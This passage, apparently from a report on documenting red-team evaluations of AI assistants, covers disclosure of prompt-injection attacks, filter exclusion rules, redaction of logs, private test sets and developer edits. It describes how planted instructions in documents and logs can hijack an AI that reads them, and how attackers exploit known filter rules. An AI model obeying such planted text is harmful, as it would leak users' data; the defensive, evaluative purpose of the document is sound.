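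| Judge's criteria | Full text | Full text | Full text |

The filter's exclusion rules need particular care because publishing them can help attackers. If the company has told the filter to ignore a certain phrase, attackers who learn the phrase can put it in their next document. Readers need the judge's criteria to know what counted as a success, and these are usually safe to publish unless they spell out dangerous instructions.

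When testers withhold an attack, readers can't judge how good it was, and a company could use security as an excuse to hide a weak test. The public version should therefore include three details that don't require a usable example: how many versions of the guide the tester tried, what an outsider would have needed to know, and how the results varied by type of attack.

The sensitivity of an attack can also change. If the printer guide works only because of the company's permission rule, it becomes less useful to attackers once the company fixes the rule. A jailbreak that works on a widely used model may stay dangerous for longer, because many companies run that model and none of them can fix it. ISED suggests sending jailbreak methods securely to the developer or to a government institute and giving the public only a general description.

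#### Proving that the text exists

If the tester publishes a hash of the planted guide with the report, and the company releases the guide a year later, readers can check that nobody has altered it. A plain hash protects long, unpredictable text but can expose short or guessable items. A computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match. An outsider who guesses a short system prompt word for word can confirm the guess in the same way. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing and keep that string secret until the release.

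#### Personal data and secrets in logs

The tester invented the customer whose record the attack tries to steal, but the rest of the document collection is real. Each trial log contains the passages the search returned, some of which will come from real tickets with names, addresses and complaints. Error messages may contain passwords.

Sensitive data in a report can cause harm even if the report isn't public. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation work can copy such data into places with weaker access controls, and that combining records can let staff identify people who were anonymous in the separate files. A team that saves every prompt to a shared folder for the security report may create a larger leak than the one it was testing for. Full logs need a deletion date and at least as much protection as the customer database.

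Replacing sensitive values in a shared log is better than deleting them. Suppose a customer's account number appears in a database result, then in an email sent outside the company, then in an error log. If the tester replaces it with "ACCOUNT-1" each time, a reader can still follow the data from one place to the next. Blanking it out would leave three gaps, and the reader couldn't tell whether the email contained the number from the database. The log should also mark any removed passages, or a reader might conclude that they were never there.

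Even a carefully redacted log may contain the attack itself. A reviewer who asks an AI assistant to summarize the log also exposes the assistant to the planted instruction. Anyone who shares such logs should label them clearly, and the assistant that reads them should have no access to email or other tools it doesn't need.

#### Private test items

Because developers can train on published attacks, ISED proposes keeping part of every test set private and comparing results on the two parts.

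Suppose the tester publishes a random half of 400 attacks and keeps the rest private. A year later, a new model resists 95% of the published attacks and 75% of the private ones. Because the split was random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, so the model has probably learned from the published attacks. The 75% is the better guide to how it would handle similar new attacks.

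How much to withhold is still debated. ISED notes that developers can use published items to generate similar training data, so only withholding a large share would reduce the risk substantially. A published dataset can also include a canary string, a unique marker that can reveal whether a model trained on the dataset but can't prevent the training. This differs from the canary values in a security test, which reveal where a secret went.

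Private items are also harder for outsiders to check. If a few of the private attacks contain a mistake, such as naming a tool that the assistant doesn't have, the system will appear to resist them. An independent body could hold the private set and inspect it. ISED considers the institutes in the international network well suited to this role.

#### Who decides on the cuts

An outside evaluator often depends on the developer for access, and the developer may want to review the report before publication. Some cuts are reasonable, such as a customer's name or a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed. Others could protect the developer's reputation, and a reader who sees only a blank space can't tell which kind of cut was made.

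ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest. In a security report, that disclosure would be more useful if evaluators also stated whether the developer could delay the report or remove text, on what grounds, and whether it did so. A statement that the developer removed two attack prompts but no results would settle most doubts. If the evaluator can't publish even the number of cuts, readers have reason to give the findings less weight.

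### The cost of recording everything

Storage is a small part of the cost of full logging. If the tester runs 1,000 trials on the support assistant, each with ten model calls of 20,000 tokens, the logs come to roughly 800 megabytes at about four characters per token and would fit on a memory stick.

Checking 1,000 logs for personal data by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours. Automated scanning is cheaper. At the price the UK AI Security Institute paid for one scanner, scanning 1,000 long transcripts would cost about £330, although someone would still have to check the results.

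Amironesei and Dunietz accept that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, but argue that thorough records can save work later because people can find information without asking around. They advise teams to document as they go, since reconstructing decisions afterwards is harder. In a security test, reconstruction may be impossible. For example, if the index has changed since a search and the log doesn't include the chunks it returned, nobody can find out what they were.

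This suggests how a team with little money should set its priorities, which the International Network leaves open. The team should first save whatever would otherwise be lost: which model answered, the retrieved chunks, the filter's verdicts and errors, and the results of tool calls. Software can record all of these automatically. Redaction, human labelling and a polished public version can wait until someone needs them. A team that can't afford to read 1,000 logs can still keep them all and read 75.

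ISED adds that expectations should depend on the system's possible impact. An assistant that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need the same record as one that can email customers' data. It is sensible to adjust the amount of testing and review this way, but low impact is a weaker reason to leave out the model version or the filter's status, which take almost no effort to record.

### The risk of rigid templates

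A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but people may start optimizing for the form's requirements. If every report had to give the attack success rate for a single attempt, developers would have a reason to lower that rate and neglect attackers who try 200 times. A company whose safety filter was down for half the test could truthfully tick "yes" in a box labelled "safety filter: yes/no". ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and wants report templates, such as one from CAISI, to remain flexible.

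AI systems also vary too much for one list to fit them all. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) responds to this problem with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals. But if two organisations customise their tests, their results may not be comparable.

As a compromise, Amironesei and Dunietz propose a common template that different domains can extend through "profiles". A profile for applications with document search could add the collection date and the number of chunks, and one for agents could add permissions and step limits. Reports using either profile would still share the template's basic fields.

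Long forms also tend to go unused. Reuel and colleagues point out that this is partly because evaluators have to enter the same facts several times. Their format takes what it can from existing records, accepts incomplete entries and shows readers what is missing. It doesn't grade entries, so evaluators can't improve a score by filling gaps with vague answers. Basic settings are almost entirely missing from their database, which suggests that voluntary reporting needs more pressure, perhaps from customers who refuse to buy on the basis of a percentage alone.

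For security reports, a short set of required fields with room for free text seems the best compromise. The tester should be able to say why a field has no value. For the support assistant's output filter verdicts, "not applicable" would mean that the assistant had no filter, "not recorded" that it had one but nobody saved the verdicts, and "withheld" that the tester has the verdicts but the company won't release them. An empty field could mean any of these, and only the first would reassure a customer.
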